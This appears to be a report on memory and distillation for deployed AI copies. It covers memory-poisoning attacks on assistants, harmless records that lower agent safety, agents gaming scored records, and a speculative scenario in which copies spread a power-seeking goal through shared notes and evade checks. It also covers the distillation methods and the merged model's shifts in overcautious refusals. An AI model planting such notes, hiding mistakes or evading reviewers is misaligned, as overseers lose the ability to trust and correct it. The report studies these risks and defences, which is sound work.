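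*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks on two deployed assistants, ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that stored the target memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. In a separate end-to-end test, planted memories changed the models' answers to related questions 41% to 74% of the time, but changed answers to unrelated questions at most 1% of the time. A general test of a copy and its memory would therefore probably miss such an entry, so the operator would need test questions close to the subject of each entry.

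Memories shared by several copies may carry more risk. *MemPoison* (2026) found that planted memories shifted the answers of ten undefended agents 55% to 67% of the time, and that entries from tools or other agents did more harm than entries from users. Filters gave only partial protection. Shared skills need at least as much care, since an agent can run a program in a skill folder without reading its code.

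These rates depend heavily on test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, with a reported success rate above 70% on most datasets, had been tested largely in idealized settings. The same caution applies here, because the effect was weaker in a fuller memory. An operator can reduce the risk by making shared reference material read-only, as Anthropic recommends, so that an agent misled by a web page can't change it.

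### Harmless records that make an agent less safe

A memory can make an agent less safe even if nobody has tampered with it. Zhao and colleagues found that records of harmless tasks had this effect even on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest of their seven models on the web-browsing test. It carried out 17% of harmful requests without the memory and 23% with it.

On that test, the memory turned some of GPT-4o's safe responses into unsafe ones. Half of these cases came from generic instructions for getting a task done, and another 45% came from steps that were harmless in the original task but risky in the new one. Retrieving more entries at once made the agent less safe, even though every entry was harmless and a person reviewing them one by one would have had no reason to delete any.

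Testing the copy with and without its memory on harmful requests can catch this, but the timing matters. Zhao and colleagues saw further decline in runs of more than 800 steps. Shao and colleagues describe an agent whose safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. A firm that tested the memory only in its first week could miss such a collapse.

Shao and colleagues also gave agents records of past successes and failures and found that some pursued whatever had scored well, at the expense of what they were supposed to do. Without the records, none of the models behaved unsafely in the same test. For example, if the customer-service copy's notes show that refunds earn high ratings, a fresh copy may give too many refunds even though every note is true.

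### Whether notes drive behaviour

Sensible behaviour that follows a sensible note was not necessarily caused by it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents' memories affect their performance by altering those memories. In most tests, performance hardly changed when they corrupted the written lessons, swapped them for irrelevant ones or replaced them with meaningless symbols. Performance usually fell substantially when they emptied the detailed records of past attempts or replaced them with irrelevant ones. The main exceptions were questions that the models could answer largely from what they already knew.

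ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Removing them lowered the agent's success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. Apparently, having something in the space for lessons helped, regardless of its content. Similar patterns appeared in newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

To check whether a copy benefits from the content of its notes, a firm measuring retained skill can also test a fresh copy with scrambled notes. If that copy does as well as one with the real notes, the benefit doesn't come from the content, and reading the notes won't explain the copy's behaviour.

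Scrambled notes would also help explain the decline in safety. In the earlier experiment, replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length brought GPT-4o's rate of harmful actions almost back to normal, but it also removed the section of past experience from the prompt. Seeing any record of past success may make an agent more ready to act. If so, rewriting the notes more carefully would help less than expected.

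The planted entries show that agents act on some notes. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, when the software retrieved an unrefined planted text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at most 24% of cases. Refined versions raised this to as much as 64%. How a note is written evidently matters a great deal, and an operator can't tell from the note alone whether a copy will follow it.

### Goals that spread through shared memory

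A copy could also plant an entry itself. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, points out that most goals a copy might briefly adopt give it no reason to influence later copies. But a copy that wanted to gain power over several months would need later copies to continue the effort. Goals like this are therefore the most likely to be written into shared memory, and Mallen thinks most of them are dangerous.

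In Mallen's example, a copy dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally leaves a note encouraging later copies to care about this too. Over time, the concern might grow strong enough that copies try to take control from the developer. Tests before release could miss the danger, because the goal was rare or absent then and testers can't easily reproduce months of notes that build on one another. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear case of it.

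One critic replied that notes which spread quickly would crowd out notes that serve a long-term plan. If an operator chose which notes to keep by their results over six months, selection would happen only twice a year, leaving little time for a note that promotes scheming to evolve. The critic also doubts that any ordinary text could turn a well-trained model with fixed weights into a schemer, and expects careless work and cheating to spread first. Vaid's experiments fit this prediction, since cheating spread through a shared record without any sign that the agents had long-term aims.

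The argument's defenders answer that a copy at work has more reason to plan ahead than a model in training, because its work persists and later copies will continue it. A company also runs many copies, and one misaligned copy could influence the rest. The critic accepts that planning ahead is more natural at work but still expects notes in plain text to be fairly safe. Memories that people can't read might be less safe.

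An operator can ask a fresh copy of the master to look for such notes, since the master didn't start with the goal. But a note persuasive enough to spread might also persuade that copy not to report it, so Mallen also suggests tracking how often copies refer to each entry. Software can count references in a memory of any size, and people can read the few entries whose counts are growing unusually fast.

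## How distillation teaches the master what a copy has learned

Notes keep only what a copy can put into words. Before resetting a copy, a firm can keep the rest by training the master to imitate it. This is distillation, with the copy as the teacher and the master as the student. Since no weights pass between them, the two models can differ in size.

### Why probabilities teach more than answers

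A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. A reader sees only that token, but the probabilities also show which others were nearly as likely and which were almost impossible.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a network that labels pictures. When shown a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability it gives "carrot". A student network that trains on these numbers learns both the label "BMW" and what a BMW resembles.

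Such small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even. At temperature T, the ratio between any two probabilities becomes its Tth root. Suppose a network gives a handwritten digit a probability of almost 1 of being a 2, one in a million of being a 3, and one in a billion of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, "3" becomes about half as probable as "2", and "7" about a third as probable as "2".

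In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it trained on the correct answers alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. Once they had corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. A copy might likewise pass on a skill, and perhaps an unwanted trait, through examples that never show it.

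### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives each possible token a probability p and the student gives it q, then

forward KL = Σ p log(p/q)

reverse KL = Σ q log(q/p)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student rarely produces a token that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often produces a token that the teacher rarely produces.

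Suppose the tax copy has written "Before entering the dividends," and that only three tokens can follow. The master must use the same weights for all other text, so it may not be able to match the copy exactly here. The table compares two students that each match the copy imperfectly.

| Next token | Teacher | Student that spreads | Student that settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
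| ask | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| guess | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| **Forward KL** | | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| **Reverse KL** | | 0.78 | 0.41 |

With natural logarithms, the forward KL of the student that spreads is 0.60 ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.39 ln(0.39/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.30), or 0.31. The reverse KL of the student that settles is 0.97 ln(0.97/0.60) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.39) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01), or 0.41.

Training on forward KL therefore favours the student that keeps both of the teacher's good options, even though it guesses 30% of the time, while reverse KL favours the one that almost never guesses but has nearly stopped asking the client. A firm that uses reverse KL could lose a sound procedure just because the copy used it less often than another.

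Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) saw the same trade-off in real models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Moving from forward to reverse KL made outputs less varied, and the best divergence depended on the task.

### Whose text the student learns from

In off-policy distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model's way of choosing what to do next.) Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning written by R1. A soft reset also works this way, and it needs only saved text, so a firm can use it even after deleting the old copy's weights.

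Its weakness is that the student practises only on text that contains none of its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. When the student later makes a mistake the teacher never made, it has not practised continuing from there, so it is more likely to make another.

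Suppose the student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers, so every later token is bad too. On average, an answer of 100 tokens will contain about 5 bad ones, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 368. If the student recovered immediately each time, the longer answer would average only one. Real students fall in between, but errors build up most in long jobs such as a tax return.

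In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student gets practice in continuing after its own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues trained small models this way on summarising, translation and arithmetic, and the improvements were 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as with the usual methods. They mostly used forward KL, so the choice of whose text to use is separate from the choice of divergence. Recent language-model projects, however, usually combine the student's text with reverse KL.

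On-policy distillation also has a weakness, because the student learns only from what it writes. If the master has never read about Alder's corrected forms, it will rarely mention them, and the tax copy will have little to reward. Thinking Machines describes this problem with company documents, where the student's chance of writing the relevant words starts at zero. Developers therefore often train the student on the teacher's text first. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), small models first imitate answers written by larger ones, then write their own and learn from the larger models' probabilities.

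### One update, step by step

A single update of on-policy distillation goes like this:

1. The software gives the student a prompt, such as a past tax return, and the student writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the answer once. For each token, it computes the probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text.
3. The software scores each token as log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
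4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The student then writes its next answer with the new weights. If the student in the table that spreads its probability writes "guess", the score is ln(0.01/0.30), or −3.40. If it writes "check", the score is ln(0.60/0.40), or +0.41. The student's average score over everything it might write is −0.78, the negative of its reverse KL, so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL.

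Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning beyond Teacher* that this is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward for every token. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward at the end of an answer, which indicates that the student failed but not where.

Thinking Machines illustrates the difference with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small model treated it as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its worst scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

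So a score measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness. Thinking Machines calls the score "unhackable", since the student can do well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. That is reassuring only if the teacher behaves well. If the customer-service copy has learned to hide its mistakes, the master will get good scores for hiding them too.

### From video games to language models

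Learning from a teacher's judgement of one's own attempts is older than large language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which an expert provides the action it would take in the situations a learner gets into. The researchers tested it on driving in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

In 2015, two groups used distillation to combine game-playing specialists. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained one network on games played by ten teachers, each a specialist in one Atari game. The student reached 89.3% of the teachers' score on average. It scored 55% higher than its teacher at Seaquest, but reached only 32% of its teacher's score at Space Invaders.

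In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) let the student play while its specialist teachers supplied the target probabilities, which gave better results than letting the teachers play. They also cite a theoretical guarantee that the loss from a student's errors grows in proportion to the length of play if it trains on its own actions, but with the square of the length if it trains only on the teacher's. Their student's performance stabilized after about 5 million frames of each game, while its teachers had trained on up to 50 million.

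Later methods also used distillation while the specialists were still learning. In *Distral*, Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) trained several workers on different tasks, along with a shared model that learned what their behaviour had in common. A KL penalty discouraged each worker from moving away from the shared model. An operator could use a similar penalty to limit how far copies diverge between resets, though it would restrain useful changes as well as drift.

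*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest early counterpart to a reset with consolidation. One network, the active column, learns a new task. The system then distils what this network learned into a second one, the knowledge base, which holds what it learned from earlier tasks. A penalty during distillation discourages changes to the weights that matter most for those earlier tasks. Schwarz and colleagues recommend resetting the active column before starting a very different task.

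### What distillation costs

Distillation takes much less compute than relearning the same skill by reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 developers started with a small model that had already trained on larger models' answers, then compared distillation and reinforcement learning as ways to improve it.

| Training after the first phase | Score on the 2024 AIME | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
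| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation used about a tenth of the processor time and produced the better model. Thinking Machines repeated the idea with their own software and raised a model's score on the same competition from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. They estimate that fine-tuning on more of a teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but this assumes that a trend would continue, since they never ran the larger training job.

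Another of their experiments is closer to a reset. They trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the checkpoint it had started from. The checkpoint reached the trained model's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and they estimated that this used 50 to 100 times less compute.

That saving doesn't account for the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines attributes the saving to the fact that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while the student only has to learn the strategy that worked. A firm about to reset a copy has already done that search, so the lower figure is the relevant one for consolidation.

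The student may not need many different prompts either. In one test, Thinking Machines trained a student on a single mathematics problem. The student attempted it 5,120 times and came close to the teacher's score on the AIME, so it had learned more than how to solve that one problem.

The firm also has to keep the old copy's weights and run them while the master trains. *REGEN* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing, scoring and weight updates must proceed together, which makes the method expensive at large scale.

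### Skills that don't carry over

A student can match its teacher on the work it trained on and still fall short elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, first studied a small model on artificial arithmetic problems, where they could control the number of operations. They measured

(student − starting model) / (teacher − starting model)

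which is the same calculation as retained skill, s. On problems of 11 to 14 operations, the range used for distillation, the student kept 93% to 96% of what the teacher had gained. On harder problems of 15 to 17 operations, it kept only 76% to 86%.

The gap was worse with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and real mathematics problems. Students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from, a smaller drop than their teachers' 11.4 points. The teachers' loss doesn't fully explain the students' loss, because students of a larger teacher that was better at the hard problems still ended 3 points below their starting level.

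Using a capable teacher together with broader training data removed the loss. So if the imaginary firm distils its tax copy using only last season's returns, it should check the new master on unusual returns and on work unrelated to tax.

A copy of the master is otherwise a promising teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. A copy probably meets the first condition because it started from the master, and six months of useful work should help it meet the second.

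### An earlier checkpoint as teacher

If training on new material has damaged the copy's behaviour, the firm can also use the earlier master checkpoint as the teacher, to restore that behaviour without discarding what the copy has learned.

Thinking Machines tried this with Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on internal company documents, then tested its knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions. Training on documents alone more than doubled its knowledge score but ruined its instruction-following. Mixing in ordinary chat helped, though no mixture fully preserved that ability. They then trained a model that had learned from 70% documents and 30% chat on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

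| Model | Knowledge of documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then taught by the original | 41% | 83% |

The last step recovered four of the six points that the mixed training had lost on instruction following. If those six points count as drift, about a third of the drift remained. The knowledge score also rose, so the recovery did not require discarding any of the new learning.

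This is better than either keeping the damaged copy or resetting it, but the test was favourable because the prompts had nothing to do with the company's documents. If the original model had also taught the student on questions about the documents, the student would probably have lost some of what it had learned about them. Suppose the tax copy has learned a better way to handle dividends and a habit of leaving out how uncertain its dividend answers are. The master can't easily correct the habit on dividend questions without also weakening the skill.

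Fine-tuning a model on its own earlier text is a poor substitute for on-policy distillation. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical setting. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch of text differs slightly from the model's usual output, so every update moves the model a little further from its original behavior. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed, and training keeps moving the student back toward it.

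*GLM-5* (2026) describes a large model whose developers use earlier checkpoints in the same way. They train it by reinforcement learning in several stages, and later stages can erode skills from earlier ones. In a final stage, they use the checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers, each on prompts from its own training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". Because a teacher scores every token, the model needs only one attempt at each prompt, instead of the 32 used in its reasoning stage.

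### Teaching a model without its notes

In context distillation, the teacher and student can have identical weights. The teacher has some extra text in its context, such as notes, and the student has to produce the same behaviour without it. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with text that the student writes. If x is the task, c is the extra text and y is the student's answer, training minimises the reverse KL between

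student(y | x) and teacher(y | c, x)

For a reset, the teacher could be a fresh master with the tax copy's notes, and the student could be the same master without them. After training, the master would check for Alder's corrected forms even with an empty context window. But this can't recover skills that weren't recorded in the notes, and it gives up the advantages of a readable memory.

Early versions put one fixed text into the weights. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) gives as examples a constitution (a set of principles for the model) and a persona. Later work extended the method to reasoning and new facts.

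Cursor uses hints to correct one mistake at a time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding job in which the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. It gets the error "Tool not found", then goes on to make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects the reward for the whole job. As a hint, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake. With the reminder in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model to move closer to those probabilities without the reminder, for that turn only.

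Cursor applied this method to habits ranging from coding style to how the model communicates. An operator could use it to correct a copy's drift without a reset, if someone had noticed the bad habit and could describe it in a hint. Cursor used the method alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, so the quality of the finished model doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

*When Context Returns* (2026) suggests testing whether the lessons have reached the weights by giving the student its notes back. If it has learned everything in them, they should make no difference. In some cases the notes still helped, a sign that the student had learned only part of them. In others they made the student less accurate, turning correct answers into wrong ones. A firm that consolidates its notes should therefore test the new master with and without them before deciding whether to keep them.

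## Combining many specialists in one model

The imaginary firm has three copies to consolidate, and each has learned things the other two haven't. If the firm distilled them into the master one after another, lessons from the coding copy might overwrite those from the tax copy. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) lets all three teach the master in the same training run, each on its own kind of work. AI companies developed the method because they often train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and conversation, but their customers want one model that does everything.

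### How the method works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, divide the process into three stages:

1. The developers fine-tune a base model on a broad mix of examples, which gives them a shared checkpoint.
2. They train one specialist per domain from that checkpoint, usually by reinforcement learning. Separate teams can do this at the same time, each with its own methods.
3. They freeze the specialists and start a student from the shared checkpoint. The student answers prompts from every domain, and the software sends each answer to the specialist for that domain, whose probabilities determine how training adjusts the student.

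For the firm, the master is the shared checkpoint and the three copies are the specialists, so only the last stage remains.

Suppose the student writes an answer y that is |y| tokens long. At each point in the answer, the student gives a possible next token v the probability q(v), and the specialist for that prompt's domain gives it p(v). Training minimises the average over all answers of

L = (1/|y|) Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

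where t runs over the tokens of the answer and v over the whole vocabulary. The inner sum is the same reverse KL divergence as with one teacher, except that p comes from a different specialist depending on the prompt.

A version that uses less compute scores only the token the student wrote, as log p − log q. Ma and colleagues limit each score to between −5 and +5, so that no single token can have an extreme effect.

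Suppose the firm trains on a batch with one prompt from each copy's work. The table shows one token from each of the student's three answers.

| Prompt | Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Specialist's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | check | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| Software repair | retry | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Customer complaint | refund | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |

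The update makes "check" more likely at that point in the tax return, "retry" slightly less likely in the repair, and "refund" much less likely in the reply to the customer. Only the customer-service copy scores the reply, so how the other copies handle refunds doesn't affect that score. But all three scores change the same weights, and the score for "refund" is larger than the other two combined.

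Answer length matters too. If the reply to the customer has 100 tokens and the software repair has 8,000, dividing by |y| gives each token of the reply 80 times the weight of each token of the repair. Ma and colleagues used batches of 2,048 prompts, with roughly a third from each domain.

### How much of each specialist survives

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model, using specialists in competition mathematics, following detailed instructions, and repairing real software. They compared it with four other ways to combine the three skills in one model. Mixed reinforcement learning trains a single model on all domains at once, and sequential training covers them one after another. Off-policy fine-tuning trains the student on the specialists' answers. Parameter merging combines the specialists' weights without further training, either by averaging them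 or by task arithmetic, which adds each specialist's changes to the shared checkpoint.

The table shows the share of each specialist's gain that the combined model kept, calculated from their test scores in the same way as retained skill. A figure above 100% means the combined model did better than the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
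| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Off-policy fine-tuning | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Sequential training | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

MOPD performed best overall mainly because it had no weak domain. Sequential training did badly at mathematics because it taught mathematics second, and the model lost some of that skill while learning to repair software. Off-policy fine-tuning was weakest on software, where a repair can take up to 50 rounds of commands and an early mistake can cause more in later rounds.

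MOPD's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less certain than it appears in the table. More than half of the lead comes from the software test, where MOPD scored 50.4% and mixed training scored 48.8%. The researchers ran that test only once per model, so the 1.6-point difference could easily be chance.

MOPD also needed far fewer answers from the student. It approached the specialists' level after about 25,000 answers on instructions and 30,000 on software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. Each specialist had already trained on a similar number, so the reduction matters mainly to a firm that already has its specialists, like the imaginary one.

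In another experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics but didn't come from the shared checkpoint. The student ended up slightly worse at mathematics than when it started. In a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each point, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1% of the problems. At the start of training, the divergence between student and teacher was about 0.19 per token with the outside model and 0.04 with the original specialist. A specialist trained from the shared checkpoint is therefore a safer teacher than a stronger outside model, provided it hasn't moved too far from that checkpoint.

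A student that imitates its teachers also can't go far beyond them. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) deals with this limit by adding a round of mixed reinforcement learning after the distillation. Ma and colleagues instead trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the combined model, then distilled those too. This raised the combined model's average share of the original specialists' gains from 94% to 99%. That round had no new software specialist, and the software score hardly changed.

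### Use in large models

Xiaomi used MOPD to build MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists specialists in search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. By default, the training combines each token's score with a reward for getting the task right, so the student doesn't depend entirely on its teachers.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
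|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

On most of the report's twelve tests, the student matched or slightly beat its best teacher. The worst exception was web search, where the student kept less than a third of the teacher's gain. Web search was also the only test where the best teacher came from supervised fine-tuning, which *Train4Merge* (2026) suggests may matter. In that paper's three domains, specialists trained by reinforcement learning passed on 138% of their gain, compared with 85% for those trained by supervised fine-tuning, whose weights had moved further from the shared checkpoint. But the resulting students' average scores differed by only about a point.

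The fall in creative writing shows that a model can lose a skill that no specialist was meant to change. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA guards against such losses in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher in areas that no specialist covers. This may not fully solve the problem, since the best teacher of creative writing for MiMo-V2-Flash was also the unchanged student.

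Other companies have used between two and twelve specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven, which cover tool use, professional work, software engineering, long documents, mathematics, code and science, and chat. The developers trained the software engineering specialist by supervised fine-tuning and the other six by reinforcement learning. The professional work specialist is closest to the firm's copies. It produces spreadsheets, slides and reports, which another model judges against reference documents because no program can reliably check their quality.

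The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest group, with twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each, including one for safety and one for knowing when not to answer. The processors can't hold all twelve at once, so the software keeps one there and swaps in the others from ordinary memory. Only one specialist scores each answer, so adding specialists doesn't increase the amount of scoring.

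Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4 both use the full-vocabulary loss, in which the student learns from the specialist's probability for every possible token. Most large projects use only the probability for the token the student wrote, so much less data has to pass between machines. But Reflection, the company that makes the model Beam, found that its full-vocabulary version took roughly as long as the single-token version.

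### Beam's two experts

Reflection divided its specialists by behavior as well as by subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agentic expert, trained in science, coding, search and other long tasks, and an alignment expert, trained in conversation, safety and admitting what it doesn't know. The student's only reward is a score from one of these experts. The agentic expert scores all answers about science and code, and the alignment expert scores all answers about safety and conversation. For instruction following and long documents, the software picks one of the two at random to score each answer.

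With separate experts, the developers could find a bad habit before it reached the final model. They had trained the alignment expert on jobs such as customer service, where it sometimes had to ask for missing details. It then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, much as Cursor's model had learned to put off risky edits. The developers reduced the habit by adding penalties.

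The merged model did about as well as the relevant expert on most tests, and sometimes better. It scored 35.1 on a test of customer service at a bank, compared with the alignment expert's 26.0, but 40.2 on a test of long software tasks, compared with the agentic expert's 43.4. Reflection also looked for what it calls split-braining, in which a merged model behaves like one expert or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. It hid hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations, and the model still solved them. But small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, sometimes had no effect, and stronger cues were needed to bring out the alignment expert's behaviour. A tax copy's habits might likewise persist in a conversation with an upset customer.

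Merging also changed how often the model refused requests. Reinforcement learning had made the alignment expert 8.3% more likely to refuse harmful requests but 10.5% less likely to answer harmless ones. During MOPD, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model refused harmful requests about 3.5% more often than before reinforcement learning and answered harmless ones about 1.6% less often. It therefore lost most of the expert's excessive caution, but also more than half of the improvement in refusing harmful requests. Training from the agentic expert on other prompts changed the same weights and may have caused this, or the student may not have fully learned to match its teacher.

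### When one specialist drowns out the others

In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (September 2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues reported much worse results for ordinary MOPD. They trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. At every size, the student with three teachers scored slightly below a student taught by only the best one. The table gives average scores on six tests.

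| Model | 9 billion weights | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Best single teacher | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Ordinary MOPD | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| MOPD with rescaled scores | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

Mathematics scores suffered most. The largest student fell from about 60% to about 59% on the two mathematics tests, although the mathematics specialist could raise it to about 64% when it taught alone. The specialist was evidently a good teacher, so the problem came from combining it with the others.

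The researchers traced it to the size of the scores. The instruction specialist's scores were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as those of the whole batch, while the mathematics specialist's were about half as spread out. At the start of training, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient (the total push on the weights) in the 4-billion-weight model, although it made up about 1% of the tokens. This was partly because dividing by |y| gives short answers as much influence as long ones, but the share was still 88% when every token counted equally.

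Their remedy is to multiply each domain's scores by

w = (spread of all scores in the batch) / (spread of scores in that domain)

where the spread is the standard deviation and w must stay between 0.25 and 4. In the example batch, suppose that customer-service scores are three times as spread out as the whole batch and tax scores half as spread out. The score for "refund" then shrinks from −3.00 to −1.00, and the score for "check" grows from +1.10 to +2.20. Neither changes sign, so each specialist still pushes in the same direction.

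Rescaling raised the average by 1.2 to 2.4 points and restored most of the lost mathematics performance. Most of the improvement came from reducing the instruction-following scores. In the 4-billion-weight model, cutting them to a quarter recovered 1.8 of the 2.2 points, while doubling the mathematics scores recovered only 1.2.

Even so, two simpler methods beat rescaled MOPD at every size. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers did best, the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fine-tuned student learned from answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, while the MOPD students could write only half as much during training. The kind of work may also matter. Li and colleagues didn't test long jobs with many rounds of commands, where fine-tuning had done worst before. For Beam, Reflection first fine-tuned the student on the two experts' data and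 answers, then closed the remaining gap with MOPD.

A firm could do the same, but should probably try the simpler methods first, since fine-tuning needs only saved answers.

### Weighting by results

A large score shows that the student and the specialist disagree, but the specialist isn't necessarily better. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each domain by how far the student's measured success falls short of the specialist's. A specialist's influence shrinks as the student catches up, and grows again if the student starts to lose the skill.

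They tried this on SmolLM3-3B, a small model, with specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following. In mathematics, the student was already at least as good as its teacher for 170 of the 200 training steps, by their running estimate, yet the two models' predictions for individual tokens still differed. A method guided by those differences would have kept pushing the student towards a teacher that was no better.

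The full method improved scores only slightly, averaging 32.2 on six tests, compared with 31.4 for ordinary MOPD and 31.5 for task arithmetic without distillation. Its code score was about a point lower than with task arithmetic alone. The method also needs a dependable measure of success in every domain, and the firm lacks one for customer service.

### Starting from merged weights

The small-model experiment started the student from merged specialists instead of the shared checkpoint, and that choice probably mattered more than the weighting. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, studied it on a larger scale, with a model that handles images as well as text and five specialists in work such as reading documents and operating software. With K specialists, the student starts from

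base + (1/K) Σ (specialist − base)

which is roughly the average of the specialists' weights. (The method also drops some of each specialist's changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.)

| Student's starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Merged specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |

A model that matched each specialist in that specialist's domain would average 70.9. Merging alone therefore captured 74% of the possible gain, and a short distillation raised this to 91%. A student that started from the base model needed 200 updates to reach the merged student's starting level. With the merged start, more elaborate ways to balance the domains no longer helped, including weighting them by how far the student lagged behind each teacher.

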